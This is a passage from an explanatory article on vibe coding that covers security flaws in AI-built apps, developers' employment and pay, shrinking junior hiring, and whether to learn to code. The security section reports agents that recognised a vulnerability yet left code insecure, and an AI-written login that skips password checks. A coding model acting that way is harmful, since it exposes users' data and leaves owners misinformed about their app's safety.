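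All of this is self-reported, and the respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys. The group labels were also somewhat unreliable, since a quarter of the 96 people whose answers could be matched had put themselves in a different group about four weeks earlier. Manjoo expected people to program as part of their jobs, but only 28 percent of the non-developers used vibe coding for work, compared with 69 percent of the professionals. Hobbies and personal projects were more common. Non-developers agreed most strongly that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise.

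### Security and upkeep

A hobby project that fails usually hurts only its owner, but the risk is much greater once an app is on the public internet and holds other people's data. In 2025 an official vulnerability record described such a failure in sites made with Lovable, a service that builds web apps from plain-language requests. Some of the sites' databases had inadequate rules about who could read which rows, so an attacker could get users' data without logging in. The record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

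Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, measured how common such flaws are. They collected 9,041 open-source apps made almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, and picked 200 at random from the web apps that were online. AI agents searched the code for weaknesses, and two of the researchers then checked each candidate by hand. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91 percent) had at least one confirmed vulnerability. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities high or critical in severity.

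In one app, the sign-in code looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking a password. The AI had left a note in the code to add the check later, which ended "For now, just log them in." The owner could type the right password, get in, and conclude that the login worked. Typing a wrong password would have exposed the fault. That test takes no knowledge of code, but it does take the habit of testing what should fail as well as what should work, which most people who aren't programmers have never needed.

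More than half of the vulnerabilities came from security rules that nobody had stated, such as that the server must check whether a user may see a record. Others came from upkeep that the AI left to the owner. One app saved database backups as files that the owner had to keep private. The owner published them on GitHub, including users' email addresses and scrambled passwords. Software also depends on components written by other people, which someone has to update when they turn out to be unsafe. An owner who thinks the app is finished won't know to do this.

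The 91 percent figure is alarming, but it isn't a failure rate for non-programmers, because Deng and colleagues did not record who had made the apps, and many professionals use Claude Code. They also had no matching set of apps written by hand, which might have done badly too. An app that runs on one computer in a print shop and never goes online avoids many of these dangers.

The most encouraging result came from an experiment in which agents repeated 70 of the tasks that had originally produced a vulnerability. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw came back in 26 percent of runs. Adding that the result should be "ready for production", a phrase anyone could type, cut this to 11 percent. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 46 percent, apparently because the agent followed them too literally. The strongest of the three models tested performed almost the same as the middle one.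 In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognized the risk but left the code insecure. A better-informed user could have helped in those cases only by reading the agent's warnings.

Some leaks don't involve faulty code. The security firm Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with four such services, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several of them, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with customers. Some of the services made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The companies behind the services objected that a public app isn't evidence of a breach, and two of them said Red Access had withheld the details they needed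 to investigate. Red Access sells protection against such leaks, but its chief executive, Dor Zvi, made a fair point about new users when he said of his mother, who makes apps with Lovable, "I don't think she will think about role-based access."

### How many people are doing this?

The wider access that Manjoo forecast has clearly arrived for small tools, but none of these studies counts the non-programmers who make software. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's own figures of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. These figures don't separate beginners from professionals, or apps that people rely on from ones they tried once and forgot. Anthropic reports that management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing occupations outside software among its users, which shows growth but not how many users work in these fields.

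## What happened to programmers' jobs and to learning to code

Manjoo wrote that the world would still need people with advanced coding skills. A reader on Slashdot wondered "how people will obtain those advanced coding skills" twenty years after companies stop hiring junior programmers. Someone would still have to give the AI the right instructions and check the result.

Three and a half years later, there are early signs of what the reader feared. Experienced programmers have mostly kept their jobs and their pay, but beginners are finding it harder to get into the field.

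### Programmers as a whole

The United States has more software developers than it did when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) counts a record 2.5 million in February 2026, up more than 400,000. The government's survey of employers gives a lower number, about 1.69 million in May 2025, partly because it leaves out the self-employed. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) uses official data and finds that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021.

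Software developers earned an average of $132,930 in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). By 2025 their average pay had risen 11 percent, before adjusting for inflation, to about $148,000. Average pay for all US workers rose 13 percent, to $69,770, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Developers still earn about twice the average, but their pay is no longer growing faster than that of other workers.

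Growth in coding jobs has also slowed. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of jobs in every industry, to separate a slump in the industries that employ coders from a problem specific to coding. They found that, even after allowing for industry trends, coder employment was growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9 percent fewer coding jobs than otherwise. The timing suggests that AI is part of the cause but doesn't prove it.

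Official statistics also distinguish "computer programmers", who mostly write code to other people's designs, from software developers, who have more say in what to build. The number of programmers in this narrow sense has been falling for decades, since long before Manjoo's column, and by 2022 there were nearly five developers for each programmer.

Job advertisements for software developers fell steeply and have partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. But developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level, while postings overall were about the same as in February 2020. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026.

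### Was it AI?

Indeed Hiring Lab notes that postings for AI-exposed occupations were already falling before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that AI did not start the decline. Tech companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then found that they had too many people. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, which made expansion more expensive. A change in US tax law that year also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software immediately. *Are Software Jobs Collapsing?* (AEI, 2025) reports that tech layoffs peaked in early 2023. Coding assistants could do far less at that time than the agents of 2026.

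Companies' explanations for their own layoffs are not a reliable guide either. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, cited AI when the company announced 4,000 job cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. They call explanations like Dorsey's "AI washing".

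New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs to check a box if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none checked it. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had checked it, in a notice covering 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Companies may have reasons not to check the box, so the true share could be higher. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argue that layoffs are the wrong measure of AI's effects. A company that needs fewer people can hire fewer instead of laying people off, which mostly hurts people looking for their first job.

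### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records, provides the most detailed evidence on beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They included only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing customers would not distort the trend. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could plausibly do or speed up, then tracked employment in each group by age.

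Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. The exposed occupations therefore had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others, a shortfall of 19 percent. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 percent.

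Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall among young workers came from companies hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to learn or to check their own work.

The 19 percent figure covers the exposed occupations, which include accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives as well as programmers, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, a separate figure that Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* credits to the first version of the Stanford study. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes the effects of the tech slump. Tech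 Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites what is apparently the same 20 percent alongside the 15 percent rise in postings, although most of the fall came before the rise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results do not show how much of the gap AI caused. When they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. One possible reason is that something else was hurting young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But AI may hurt graduates in particular because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

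The gap is also much smaller in a large government survey, about 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the ADP data. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen controlled for changes in each firm's overall hiring in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They think other causes explain at least part of the earlier decline.

The end of the pandemic boom cannot explain everything, though. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and had lost that advantage by November 2022, but the gap among young workers kept widening for more than three years after that. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has a good estimate of how large a part.

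Recent graduates are having a hard time too. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 percent. For all college graduates aged 22 to 27, it was 5.6 percent at the end of 2025, according to Ember's *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*. The two figures may not cover quite the same people, but a computing degree no longer guarantees a job, partly because so many students chose the subject during the boom.

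Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University, told the Associated Press that he had sent out hundreds of applications and mostly heard nothing back. A civil engineering firm eventually hired him to promote AI to its staff. Colleges say most of their graduates find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI.

### Will experienced programmers be next?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, design and write the code, and then test, maintain and answer for the result. AI has compressed the middle layer, designing and writing the code. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outer layers will resist automation even if models become much more capable, because deciding what to build depends on what users, managers and regulators want, and because people have to be accountable for what a company ships. They cite a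 study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

If they are right, even perfect AI-written code would change fairly little, and employment among experienced engineers should hold up as the models improve. Juniors could still lose out, because execution is a large part of their work. But companies would have a reason to keep hiring some of them and to teach them much earlier to plan and check work.

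A gloomier view is that beginners are only the first to be affected. AI took over the easiest tasks, which juniors mostly did, and as agents get better at planning and checking, people with five years of experience will be next, and then people with ten. On this view, the employment gap should spread to older workers, and senior postings should eventually fall. The Stanford data contain a hint of this. Workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations have fallen behind by 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the sample, though only the larger estimate is statistically significant.

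So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because there is no clear gap for experienced workers and senior roles dominate the new postings. But the payroll data end in June 2026, so they capture little of the newest agents' effects. The argument from accountability also has a weakness, because a company will need someone to answer for its software but may not need as many people as before. If one engineer can supervise agents that do the work of five, the company doesn't need the other four for accountability.

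Narayanan and Kapoor argue that supervising agents takes a lot of time and effort. They also argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision, so people move on to harder ones. This has happened throughout the history of software, but it can continue only as long as there are harder decisions that people make better than AI does.

Neither view answers the Slashdot reader's question about where experts will come from. A company saves money by hiring only experienced engineers whom other companies have trained, but if every company does this, the supply will eventually run short. It is too early to see a shortage in 2026, since people who started work in 2022 have only about four years of experience. An early sign would be rapidly rising pay for senior developers.

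### When cheaper software creates jobs

Even if each program takes less work, programmers as a group may not lose jobs, because people buy more software when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes developers 50 percent more productive, so 67 can do work that used to take 100. If people want 20 percent more software, there will be 80 jobs. If they want 50 percent more, there will be 100, and if they want twice as much, 133. Economists call demand elastic when the amount people buy rises by a larger percentage than the price falls.

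Demand for software has long been elastic. Bessen found that output per developer rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, and the number of developers still grew. Productivity growth sped up from 3.9 percent a year before 2022 to 6.0 percent afterward, but output grew even faster. Much demand is probably still unmet, since many small programs were never worth writing at the old price.

Bessen also describes how this protection can end. In the 19th century, machines made cloth so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for decades. By the middle of the 20th century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, so lower prices no longer increased sales much, and further automation cut jobs. The same could happen in software if people stopped wanting new products, or if making software no longer required human labor. Crane and Soto point out that businesses need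 time to develop new products, so demand may respond too slowly to prevent job losses in the short run.

More programming jobs could still come with lower pay. Developers earn about twice the average partly because few people can do what they do, and Manjoo expected AI to make programming a common skill. If many more people could build the kind of software that companies pay developers to build, developers' pay would probably fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a more exact account by Autor and Thompson, in which the effect on wages depends on which parts of a job technology takes over. If those parts need little expertise, the remaining workers do harder work and may earn more, even if there are fewer of them. If they are the expert parts, wages may fall. AI now does some of both kinds of work for programmers, which may be one reason their average pay has not changed much relative to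 everyone else's.

### Should children still learn to code?

Many students now seem to share Manjoo's doubts. Data from the National Student Clearinghouse show that undergraduate enrollment in 2025 fell 11 percent in computer science and 26 percent in computer programming, which focuses on coding rather than theory. Enrollment only shows what students expect to need, and they may be overreacting to a few bad years. If so, those who graduate around 2029 will face less competition. The subject was still in the news in November 2025, when The New York Times (2025) ran another opinion essay on AI and computer science.

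The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers, testers and quality assurance analysts to grow 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, much faster than the average for all occupations. But a ten-year forecast depends heavily on how capable AI becomes, which is very hard to predict.

The better argument for studying computer science is that it teaches more than writing code. McKelvey Connect's *The CS Degree Isn’t Dead. The Entry-Level Pipeline Is* (2026), a page from Washington University's engineering school, tells students that employers now take the use of AI coding tools for granted and that engineers who can "reason clearly about systems" will remain in demand. The school has an interest in saying so, but there is some independent support. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents in which the developers asked for help understanding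 existing code 19 percent of the time and for new code 13 percent of the time. The developers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

Whether a child should learn to code depends on what they want to do. Someone who will only need small tools for another job can probably skip learning Python, since knowing that job well seems to matter more. Someone who wants to build software for a living still has good reason to learn to read and write code, if only to notice an agent's mistakes.

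Learning to code may be harder, however, when AI can do every exercise. Newer developers told Clive Thompson that their skills were weakening, and they may be right. Fawzy and colleagues found a link between coding by hand and checking AI's work, which suggests that practice builds useful habits. But neither source followed beginners over time, so neither shows that AI caused a loss of skill.

The Stanford study suggests why practical experience may become more valuable. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained on the job, while employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal education. The second pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for degrees, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the findings hold up, students can still learn the theory in a classroom but will have more trouble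 finding a junior job where they can learn the rest.
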